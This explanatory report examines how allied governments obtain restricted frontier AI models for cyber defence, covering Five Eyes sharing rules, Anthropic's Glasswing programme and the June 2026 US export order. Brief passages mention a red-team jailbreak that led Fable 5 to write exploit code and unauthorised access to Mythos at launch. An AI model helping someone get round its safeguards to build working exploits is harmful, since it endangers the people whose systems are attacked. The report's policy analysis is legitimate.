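# How allied governments get access to restricted frontier AI models, and what the Five Eyes share about them

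## The Five Eyes, restricted AI models and the kinds of access a government can have

The Five Eyes is the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Its agencies have pooled intercepted communications since the 1940s, and they now also work together on defending computer networks. In 2026 this defensive work began to depend on tools that none of the five governments owns. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the frontier models best at finding and exploiting software flaws come from a few American companies. Some of these are restricted models, which means the company offers them (or a version with fewer safeguards) only to users it has approved. A British or Australian agency that wants access must ask the company, and the US government can overrule the company's approval.

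### Agreements between agencies

The partnership grew out of codebreaking in the Second World War. On 5 March 1946 Britain and the United States signed an agreement, first called BRUSA and later UKUSA, on signals intelligence, which is intelligence from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. Canada joined in 1948 and Australia and New Zealand in 1956, according to *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010), a press release from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. Britain and the United States promised to give each other what they produced "without request and as a matter of routine", a passage Newsday quoted when the governments published the early texts.

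Under that promise, an intelligence service in one of the five countries needs a reason to withhold something from the other four, whereas services in most friendly countries share with each other only when they see a reason to.

The arrangements have wide escape clauses, though, and are less formal than the word "alliance" suggests. Canada's terms with the United States were set out in a letter of 27 May 1949, in which the chairman of the Communications Research Committee of Canada (1949) proposed them to his American opposite number and asked for a reply. The NSA's date of 1948 is earlier than the letter, which followed eighteen months of informal talks. Under the terms, either side could post liaison officers to the other's centres, withhold anything whose release it thought prejudicial to its national interest, and end the arrangement "on reasonable notice".

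The agreement now in force is secret. When Privacy International published *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018), the lawsuit it had brought with a Yale Law School clinic had produced appendices up to 1961, but the campaign group had still not seen the current text. Outsiders can see agreements between agencies and decades of practice. The Five Eyes has no governing council that could bind its members, so it has no policy on AI models comparable to the European Union's law. A "Five Eyes" statement about AI is a text that officials from the five governments have agreed on.

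Every country outside the five is a third party. The term reflects the American point of view, and the NSA's archive page *UKUSA Agreement Release* refers to Australia, Canada and New Zealand as "Second Parties". Third parties such as Norway, Denmark and Germany cooperate closely with the five but receive intelligence case by case.

Members were not treated equally at first, either. The State Department's *Documents Relating to the Exchange of Classified Military Information* include terms that American and British negotiators settled in January 1950. Under these terms, Britain and Canada could exchange most American military information without asking the United States, but Britain could pass such information to Australia or New Zealand only if it belonged to a project that the British and American governments had both agreed to open to them.

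### How one report travels

Classified American intelligence has a line at the top and bottom of the page that gives its level of secrecy and the countries that may have it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets the rules for these lines in a manual it released under a freedom of information request (ODNI, 2021). Suppose NSA analysts write a secret report on how a foreign hacking group breaks into a common make of office router.

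They first mark the report SECRET//NOFORN, for "not releasable to foreign nationals". No foreign government, whether Britain's or Brazil's, may then receive it in any form unless the NSA, as the originator, gives permission. The marking is the most restrictive of its type, and *A Quick Reference Guide to Two Dissemination Controls*, a Defense Security Service pamphlet for Pentagon staff, advises using it "as sparingly as possible".

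The NSA then decides that its partners should know about the routers. Its analysts cut the paragraph that would give away the source, and a disclosure officer reviews the rest. ODNI's *Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence*, the directive that governs such decisions, requires the officer to expect that sharing the report will bring an identifiable benefit to the United States and that the recipients will protect it adequately. The NSA sends out the new version marked SECRET//REL TO USA, FVEY. REL TO stands for "releasable to" and FVEY is the code for the five countries, so the report is still NOFORN for every other country.

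Now the Australian Signals Directorate, which has a copy of the report, learns that a Japanese ministry uses the same routers. It can repair Australian routers at once, but it cannot send Tokyo the report or a summary of it until the NSA agrees. If the NSA agrees, the report's marking becomes SECRET//REL TO USA, JPN, FVEY. Japan may then read the report but may not pass it on either.

Under originator control, also called the third-party rule, whoever produced a piece of intelligence decides who else may see it. In the version that Britain and the United States adopted in 1961, which Privacy International obtained, the recipient will not release information "to a third Government without the approval of the releasing Government" and will not use it for any purpose other than the one given. Some governments have counted their own oversight bodies as third parties. Privacy International criticises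 this with good reason, since a parliamentary committee then needs a foreign agency's consent to inspect its own country's spies. Under ODNI's *Criteria for Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence*, US agencies also may not release intelligence that came from another government without that government's consent.

The system is bureaucratic but fairly predictable. When one US agency wants to release another's report to a foreign government, the originating agency should normally answer a routine request within seven working days. If it refuses, it must give its reasons in writing, and it must consider any alternative wording the requester offers. If the two agencies still disagree, the Director of National Intelligence decides.

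### The agencies that do the cyber work

Six agencies handle most of what the five governments do together on computer security.

| Country | Agency | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| United States | National Security Agency (NSA) | Collects foreign signals intelligence and protects military and other national security systems; part of the Defense Department |
| United States | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Helps defend civilian government networks and services such as power and water; part of the Department of Homeland Security |
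| United Kingdom | National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Advises government, companies and the public and helps them through serious attacks; part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency |
| Australia | Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) | Collects signals intelligence, conducts cyber operations and runs the Australian Cyber Security Centre |
| Canada | Communications Security Establishment (CSE) | Collects foreign signals intelligence and runs the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security |
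| New Zealand | Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB) | Collects signals intelligence and runs New Zealand's own National Cyber Security Centre |

CISA is the exception because it defends networks and has no espionage arm. In the other five cases, the people who repair systems belong to the same organisation as people who break into them, or work in the next building. An agency like that could use a model that finds software flaws either to fix them or to exploit them, and a company deciding whether to supply it has to consider both uses.

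### Why companies hold some models back

Large programs contain mistakes, and a few let an outsider take control. To find one, a researcher typically reads the code, notices a place where the program fails to check data that it should, and builds an input that triggers the mistake. The hard part is turning the resulting crash into control of the machine, and a working method for doing that is called an exploit.

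A defender goes through all of this to write a repair, and wants the exploit as proof that the flaw is serious. An attacker follows the same steps but leaves out the repair, so a company cannot train a model to be very good at defense and useless for attack. The company can try to control who uses the model and what it will do for them.

Timing also matters, because a zero-day is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it. Even once a fix exists, it has to reach every machine that runs the software, which can take months in a hospital or a water company, and an attacker needs only one machine without it. On 22 June 2026 the cyber agencies of the five countries jointly warned that AI lowers the barriers for attackers and shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation, though it also helps defenders find flaws earlier, according to a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird.

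Companies have responded by giving defenders a head start. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, offers the same underlying model in two forms: Claude Fable, which has strong safeguards and is meant for general release, and Claude Mythos, which is for approved users. This approach is reasonable, but it delays access for everyone who isn't approved. A ministry in Ottawa runs much the same operating systems and routers as a department in Washington, and if only the department has the model, it will learn about vulnerabilities in both governments' systems before the ministry does.

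### Five kinds of access

When officials and journalists say that a government "has access" to a model, they may mean any of five kinds of access. What the government can do with the model depends on which kind it has.

The most common kind of access is remote use through a company's programme. The model stays on computers run by the company or its cloud supplier, and government staff send it code or questions over a network and get answers back. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives vetted organisations a restricted model for defensive work, works this way. A cyber agency with this access can search its own software for flaws and start fixing them. It cannot inspect the model's workings or count on having it next month, because the company sets the limits on use and can close the account. Staff must also send their material outside the agency, which matters more to a spy agency than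 to a bank, because sending code from a sensitive system to a foreign company's servers is already a disclosure.

Pre-release testing has a different purpose, which is to learn how capable a model is and how easily a user could get round its safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both do this kind of testing. A good test can help a country's cyber agencies anticipate what attackers may be able to do in six months, but permission to test a model does not include permission to run it on the tax authority's software.

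A company can also give a government use of a model with its safeguards relaxed. Some safeguards come from training, which leads the model to refuse dangerous requests, and others are separate filters that block certain questions or answers. Both hinder legitimate security work, because a request for a working exploit looks much the same whether it comes from a government tester or a thief. With the safeguards relaxed, the model will go on to prove that a suspected flaw is real. A company can combine this setting with other kinds of access. Remote users may or may not have it, and testers often need it because they otherwise end up testing the filters instead of the model. Relaxing the safeguards also makes a stolen password much more dangerous.

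A government can have a model deployed on its own classified network. Such networks have no ordinary connection to the internet, so analysts can give the model material that they could never send to a company's servers, but the company also finds it much harder to monitor how they use it. The best-known example is Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic built "exclusively for U.S. national security customers" and that only people who work in classified environments can use. The models refuse less often when a user gives them classified material, and Anthropic improved how well they understand intelligence documents, languages that matter to national security and cybersecurity data. The company announced them in June 2025, and a person familiar with the product said that they could run at the top secret level, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national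 security focus* (2025). Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on US classified networks.

Under those terms, an allied agency cannot become a customer. A GCHQ analyst may read an NSA report marked for release to the Five Eyes, even one written with Claude Gov's help, but that gives the analyst no right to use Claude Gov.

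American agencies' own access to these models has proved less secure than it looked. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an article on a little-known site, recounts the events from an appeals court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Defense Department (which now calls itself the Department of War), told his staff to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Anthropic would not give up its bans on using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". On 3 March Hegseth declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a supply chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. By June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The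 Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

Anthropic challenged the label in court and lost on 25 September (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). The panel split two to one. In a separate case, a judge had earlier found that the Pentagon acted illegally against the company (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*). So a classified network gives a government's analysts some protection if the company changes its mind, but none if their own political leaders do.

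A government has the fullest access when it holds the model's weights. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model. The government could copy the model, retrain it, remove its safeguards and keep using it after a quarrel with the company or with Washington, though it would not get the next version. When a model is deployed on a classified network, the file may also sit on machines in a government building, but the company's contract and technical controls still limit what the customer may do with it. ODNI's directive on foreign governments distinguishes between "disclosing" intelligence, which means showing it to a foreign recipient who keeps no copy, and "releasing" it, which means handing over a copy to keep. Remote use of a model resembles disclosure, while handing over the weights would be release, which nobody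 can undo once another government has copied the file.

### Who decides

Under the same directive, decisions to give intelligence to foreigners are "inherently U.S. governmental functions", and only government officials may make them. Requests for intelligence go from one agency to another, but an ally that wants a restricted model deals first with a company, which has customers, a reputation and its own views on acceptable use. The company owes the ally nothing under UKUSA, and the ally has no seven-day rule to invoke.

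Sharing was simpler when the agencies owned the tools. In the Canadian letter of 1949, each side agreed to give the other information about the "machine aids" and techniques relevant to the other's codebreaking. The NSA could do that with its own methods, but with a commercial model it is a customer and cannot share what it only has permission to use. The American and British terms of 1950 already distinguished privately owned information from the government's own, and let the country of origin decide whether a Commonwealth country could have the private information. The American marking system still has a label, PROPIN (for "proprietary information"), for material that a firm has given the government in confidence. An agency may send this material outside the federal government only if both the firm and the originator of the intelligence give permission.

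An ally that wants a restricted model needs much the same two permissions, and in June 2026 the US government withdrew the second. US officials directed Anthropic to block access by foreign nationals, and the company disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Alston & Bird. Parts of the NSA then also lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 2026). About two weeks after the block, the US government let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American firms again (South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, 2026).

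## Company partner programmes: Project Glasswing and its extension to allied countries

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it off general sale. It gave the model first to about 50 organisations that it had chosen itself, through Project Glasswing. The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven partners, all of them American. Most are technology and security companies, such as Microsoft, Google, Apple and CrowdStrike, and the others include the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic did not name the other forty or so, which build or maintain software that many other organisations depend on.

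### What the first partners received

In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human help. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system used in many firewalls. It let an outsider crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The model also combined several flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to get from an ordinary user's account to complete control of the machine.

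Anthropic chose partners based on the importance of the code they maintained, and most organisations could not apply. Volunteers who maintained open-source software could request access through a separate scheme. Partners could search their own software and open-source code for flaws, examine finished programs without seeing the source code, and run penetration tests (simulated attacks authorised by the system's owner). Anthropic covered the first $100 million of use. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

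Anthropic briefed senior officials across the US government on Mythos before giving anyone outside the company access to it, according to heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*. Those briefed included CISA and the Commerce Department. By late April, Anthropic had also joined OpenAI in briefing staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026).

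Despite being briefed, CISA, which helps defend American power and water companies, still could not use the model two weeks after the launch, two sources said in Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The NSA, whose work includes breaking into foreign networks, was already using it despite its parent department's dispute with Anthropic, and CAISI was reportedly testing it. Sean Cairncross, who heads the White House Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), was negotiating access for more civilian agencies. CISA later got the model and ran it on federal code, according to Paubox, a vendor's blog that summarised a Reuters report.

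Allied governments had little part in the launch. Anthropic offered to work with "local, state, and federal representatives", all of them American. The clearest exception was AISI in London, which had access to Mythos Preview as a tester. According to Anthropic, AISI and CAISI had already tested the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before those models were released, under agreements with the company. Some of the forty unnamed partners may also have been foreign.

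### The White House objects

In late April, Anthropic proposed adding about 70 organisations, which would have brought the total to about 120. The White House told the company it opposed the plan. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that the Wall Street Journal broke the story and that an unnamed official gave Bloomberg two reasons for the opposition.

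One concern was security, since more users meant more chances of misuse. The worry had some basis, because a small group from a private online forum had got into Mythos on launch day. Anthropic said it was investigating, according to an AFP report in The Star, *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access*.

The official also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing down the government's own work, including the NSA's. This objection is harder for allies to overcome than concerns about misuse, which better vetting can address, because a shortage of computing power counts against every new user, however trustworthy. A Canadian power company would draw on the same supply as the NSA, and the White House had made clear that the NSA should come first.

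Neither report describes a legal order. The White House stated its opposition, and five weeks later Anthropic announced an expansion more than twice as large as the one officials had opposed. Anthropic said the expansion followed several weeks of close collaboration with the US government and others. Neither side has explained publicly what changed. New money for computing may have helped. Anthropic had raised $65 billion in the meantime and, according to The Next Web, wanted funds partly to run Mythos on a larger scale.

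### Who joined in June

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, says that about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries would join once they met the company's security requirements. Anthropic looked for organisations where a successful attack on their code would be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware were better represented than before. The statement names no partners or countries, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to identify the new organisations.

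The list of countries comes from the Financial Times, which cited one unnamed person familiar with the matter. Durán's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* separates that report from the company's statement. The newspaper listed the four other Five Eyes countries, eight in continental Europe (France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium and Sweden), and India, Japan and South Korea. It also reported access for NATO, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, and companies including Samsung and the login provider Okta.

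Of these organisations, Samsung, Okta, SK Telecom, NATO and the Korea Internet & Security Agency then confirmed that they were joining, according to CPO Magazine.

Durán's headline puts Australia "among new partners", but this does not show that the Australian government has access, because Glasswing's partners are organisations rather than countries. An Australian partner could be the Australian Signals Directorate, a hospital group or a billing software firm. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported a week later that more than 200 "companies and governments" had access, so some governments were included. None of these reports identifies a government agency in Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand as a new partner.

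The evidence is better for South Korea, a third party to the Five Eyes, because its internet security agency confirmed its own place. NATO's confirmation covers NATO as an organisation and does not show that its members' defence ministries had access. If the Financial Times had the list right, Five Eyes membership gave no visible priority, since Britain appeared beside India and neutral Switzerland. That would make sense if Anthropic was giving more weight to important software than to alliances.

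A government may still benefit when only companies have the model, whatever country they are in. Many of the new partners were vendors whose products governments use, and when a vendor repairs a flaw, every customer can install the repair. These repairs don't help with software that a ministry wrote itself, such as a tax system from the 1990s. To check that software, the ministry needs its own access to the model or a contractor with permission to use it on the ministry's behalf.

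The foreign partners had only recently joined when Anthropic offered Glasswing members an upgrade to Mythos 5 on 9 June. A US government order on 12 June ended their access to the new model.

### OpenAI's wider circle

OpenAI also restricted its cyber models, but gave far more people access. In April it released GPT-5.4-Cyber through its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree on*, the model was weaker than Mythos at finding flaws, but OpenAI offered it to thousands of vetted defenders when Anthropic had about fifty partners. By June, Axios reported, OpenAI was offering vetted researchers and organisations a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer safeguards, which they could use to hunt for bugs, study malicious software and work out how an attack had been carried out.

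OpenAI's Daybreak programme takes the same approach. The Hacker News (2026) compared it with Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which then gave security professionals access to less powerful Claude models with fewer restrictions. Both programmes tested whether applicants did legitimate security work. Glasswing's test was how much the world depended on an organisation's code, which would be much harder for a small security team in Wellington to pass.

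There is little evidence that allied governments joined Daybreak. CPO Magazine reported that OpenAI had promised "EU entities" access to GPT-5.5-Cyber for testing, but this does not show that they received it, and they are outside the Five Eyes.

### Should a company choose?

The best argument for letting Anthropic choose who gets access is that it could act at once. Its launch partners had already been working with Mythos for several weeks when the announcement was made, while the US government still hadn't given its own civilian cyber agency access two weeks afterwards. Speed mattered because Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months and thought they might release them without safeguards. An international committee would probably have needed much of that time to agree on its members.

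Between April and July, the early partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws, according to *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal. Anthropic thinks the true effect was at least five times larger, since only some partners answered its survey.

These figures come from the company and its partners, and listing a flaw does not fix it. Bruce Schneier, a veteran writer on computer security, complained after an earlier progress report that almost none of the flaws had been patched. His *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* also objected that the company was asking for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic partly agrees, and wrote in June that the bottleneck was now checking, disclosing and patching flaws. That weakens the case for limiting access to very few users, because the people who write patches need help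 too.

Anthropic also knew more about the model than anyone else. It had watched Mythos build exploits and was designing the safeguards that might one day make a general release possible. The software developer Simon Willison, who had no part in the decision, supported the restriction in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

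But knowing how a model takes over a Linux server does not help a company decide whether Canada's cyber agency should get access before Brazil's. Anthropic published no criteria for choosing countries and no way for a government to appeal. It also had money at stake, because it had filed confidentially to go public the day before it announced the June expansion. Axios reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying the company for access. A foreign ministry that does the same depends on a private firm's decision, whatever the firm's intentions.

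Critics are largely right that a private firm was ranking states, at least in effect. Anthropic may have meant only to rank software, but the result favoured countries with large software vendors and well-connected infrastructure companies. The critics do leave out the US government's role. US officials opposed one expansion and worked with Anthropic on the next, and an ally left off the June list could not tell who had made that decision.

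Letting the company choose who got access was defensible in April, when the task was to get a few dozen software makers started quickly. It is much harder to defend when the users are governments, which need to plan around a tool for years. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* calls Mythos and Fable a real gain for defenders, "but only if access to these capabilities remains reliable and uninterrupted". Glasswing did not guarantee allied governments that kind of access.

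### The terms in December 2026

When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only some US organisations could use it. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* said the company was coordinating with the US government to admit international partners as quickly as possible. On 6 October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into a larger Cyber Verification Program (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Security teams can now apply for access, and the programme has covered Mythos 5.2 since its release in November.

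Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page for applicants, sets out the rules. All three levels of access include Mythos 5.2 but differ in how much offensive work the model will help with.

| Level | Who may apply | Main uses | Users | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, studying malicious software, confirming flaws | No default limit | Two days |
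| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised simulated attacks, writing exploits | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids | The highest-risk authorised testing | Up to 25 | No target |

Under the published rules, foreign governments can apply. The page lists a "government team" among the applicants, sets out the evidence that a government red team (staff who play the attacker) must supply, and has no rule about nationality. The US government and Anthropic together review every application for Specialized Access, but the page mentions no such review for the other two levels. On paper, a British ministry that wants to check its own code could have Mythos 5.2 within days of applying. Former Glasswing members move to Specialized Access and need no new approval for current models.

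Anthropic has kept wide discretion to refuse applicants. According to the October version of the page, it considers an applicant's legal environment, the risk that someone could divert the model's capabilities, and the risk that a government could compel access. It also takes "a more cautious approach" to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. The cyber agencies of Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand all belong to signals intelligence services, so the Five Eyes bodies with the most expertise may face closer scrutiny than a health ministry would. The same page said that Anthropic was still working with the US government to make more organisations eligible abroad, which implies that some were still ineligible.

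Approval covers work on an organisation's own code and systems. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw it "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The price has fallen to $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of what the first partners were due to pay, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. By default, users must also let the company keep their data for 30 days to look for misuse. For a foreign agency, this means an American company holds a record of the weak points in the agency's systems for a month.

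Anthropic gave American agencies another option on 30 November by making Mythos 5.2 available in AWS GovCloud, a part of Amazon's cloud built for US government work. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026) says approved customers can use the model there on material covered by US arms export rules. An Amazon executive quoted in the announcement said US citizens operate the service. The offer is for verified US public-sector teams, and Anthropic announced no counterpart for allied governments.

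## The US export control order of June 2026, which cut off allies and adversaries alike

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department forbade Anthropic to give any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5 without a licence. The order made no exception for the Five Eyes, so Anthropic needed the same licence to serve Britain's cyber agency as to serve China's, and it needed one for its Canadian employees. The department withdrew the order 18 days later, before any court had ruled on whether it was legal.

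### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), US officials, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to get round Fable's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities.

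Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a narrower method. They used it to get Fable 5 to point out several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic argued in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the finding was minor because every other model it tried, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

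US officials took the report far more seriously. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, who had led AI policy at the White House, as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that it refused. An official similarly told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*). However, a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Both accounts come from interested parties, and both may be partly true if officials changed their minds after hearing from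 Amazon.

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, told the company to obtain a licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to the Bloomberg report *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026). Anthropic complained that he gave no details of the security concern. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, and that evening it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

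Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, but Lutnick's order also covered foreigners inside the United States, so blocking foreign addresses would not have been enough. Many people also reach a model through another company's product. When a bank's coding tool sends Fable 5 a question, Anthropic can see the bank's account but not the nationality of the programmer who typed the question. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for businesses, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), adds the case of automated agents that call the model on behalf of foreign staff.

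This explains the shutdown of Fable 5 better than that of Mythos 5. Anthropic knew each Mythos 5 partner and could have asked it to check its own staff, though that would have been hard to do in 90 minutes on a Friday evening. Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that cutting everyone off may also have served a political purpose, because it gave American customers a reason to complain to Washington. By Sunday, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, had signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

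### What allied governments lost

For most allied officials, the immediate loss was Fable 5, which had been on public sale for three days. They could go back to Claude Opus 4.8 because the order did not cover Anthropic's older models. Very few organisations had Mythos 5 yet, and no allied government appears among them in published accounts. Allied members of Glasswing mainly lost an upgrade they had just been promised.

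The order's effect on Mythos Preview, the model that had started Glasswing in April, is less clear. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes Lutnick's order as applying to "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model", and Anthropic said at once that access to all its other models would continue. Legally, then, an ally that already had Mythos Preview could keep it. In practice, access was uneven. Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos still accessible to early users despite US shutdown order* reports that Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos confirmed to Bloomberg that they still had the model, but both are American, and it was unclear how Anthropic was deciding which members kept access. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that Anthropic offered Mythos to the European Union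 in early June after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost that access within days. Public reporting does not settle whether any government agency in Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand was using Mythos Preview on 12 June, or whether it could still do so on 13 June.

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes allies' cyber capabilities as "stunted by the loss". That seems too strong for models that had been out for three days. But an ally that had begun to plan its defensive work around Mythos 5 lost the ability to plan, and US officials had not told it how long the block would last.

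An administration official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the US government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. This was one of the government's reasons for the block, and it should have worried allies more than the block itself, because it implied that they would get the model and start looking for the same flaws in their own systems only once American systems were safe.

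### The law behind the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. Lutnick relied on one provision of each.

Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act lets the government set interim controls on "emerging" or "foundational" technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The section was the basis for the general claim that frontier models are among the technologies the department may control.

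Section 744.22(b) of the Regulations covers cases where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. In such cases, the bureau may inform a person that they now need a licence for exports that did not require one before. Lutnick wrote that officials feared this kind of diversion.

An is-informed letter goes privately from the bureau to one company and takes effect at once, whereas an agency issuing an ordinary regulation publishes a draft and waits for comments. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) says Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to American chip companies, usually about particular Chinese customers. The bureau does not have to consult the rest of the government before sending one. Jeffrey Kessler,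 who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had gone through no interagency review and had not needed one, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they have no vote on an is-informed letter.

The other piece of law is the deemed export rule, which treats giving controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The rule exists because an engineer can carry knowledge home without shipping anything. It is why Lutnick's order covered foreign staff in San Francisco as well as foreign customers abroad.

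### A Canadian engineer in California

Suppose a Canadian engineer works for a software company in San Jose on a temporary visa. She types a question about her employer's code into Fable 5 and gets an answer. The model runs on computers in California, so neither the question nor the answer leaves the state. Anthropic would have needed a licence for this only if several conditions were met.

The order applies to her only if she is a foreign person, which she is because she is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. If she held a green card, the order would not apply to her, even though she would still be Canadian.

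Fable 5 must also count as "technology", which the Regulations define as information required to develop, produce or use some other item. The law firm Mayer Brown points out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that Lutnick never identified the other item. The Biden administration's January 2025 rule for AI models controlled their weights, and the Trump administration then moved to rescind it. No rule before the June 2026 order had treated a running model as controlled technology.

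Anthropic must also have "released" the technology to her, and this is the hardest step to accept. She has seen only a few paragraphs of text. The weights and source code are still on the server, and she could not rebuild Fable 5 from the answer any more than a bank customer could rebuild the bank's software from an account statement.

If all of this holds, Anthropic has made a deemed export to Canada. Section 744.22 concerns countries such as China and Russia, but Lutnick required a licence for every country, so Anthropic would have had to apply for one before letting her use the model. The American at the next desk could send the same question without a licence.

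If she flies home to Toronto and asks again, the deemed export rule no longer applies, because she is outside the United States. Commerce would instead have to argue that Anthropic had sent the model to Canada, even though the weights stayed in California.

The department would have a stronger case with a Canadian who works at Anthropic and handles the weights directly. The Harvard Law Review essay accepts that giving someone the weights is probably a release of technology. Rozenshtein agrees that export law fits weights best, but he warns that an order limited to them might shut out some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards. Such an order would also not have affected an allied ministry, which never receives the weights.

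### Is access to a model an export?

In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau told companies that letting a foreigner use software over a network is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Cloud companies relied on those opinions to build their businesses, and Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. In a 2016 rule, the bureau added that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because such access reveals nothing.

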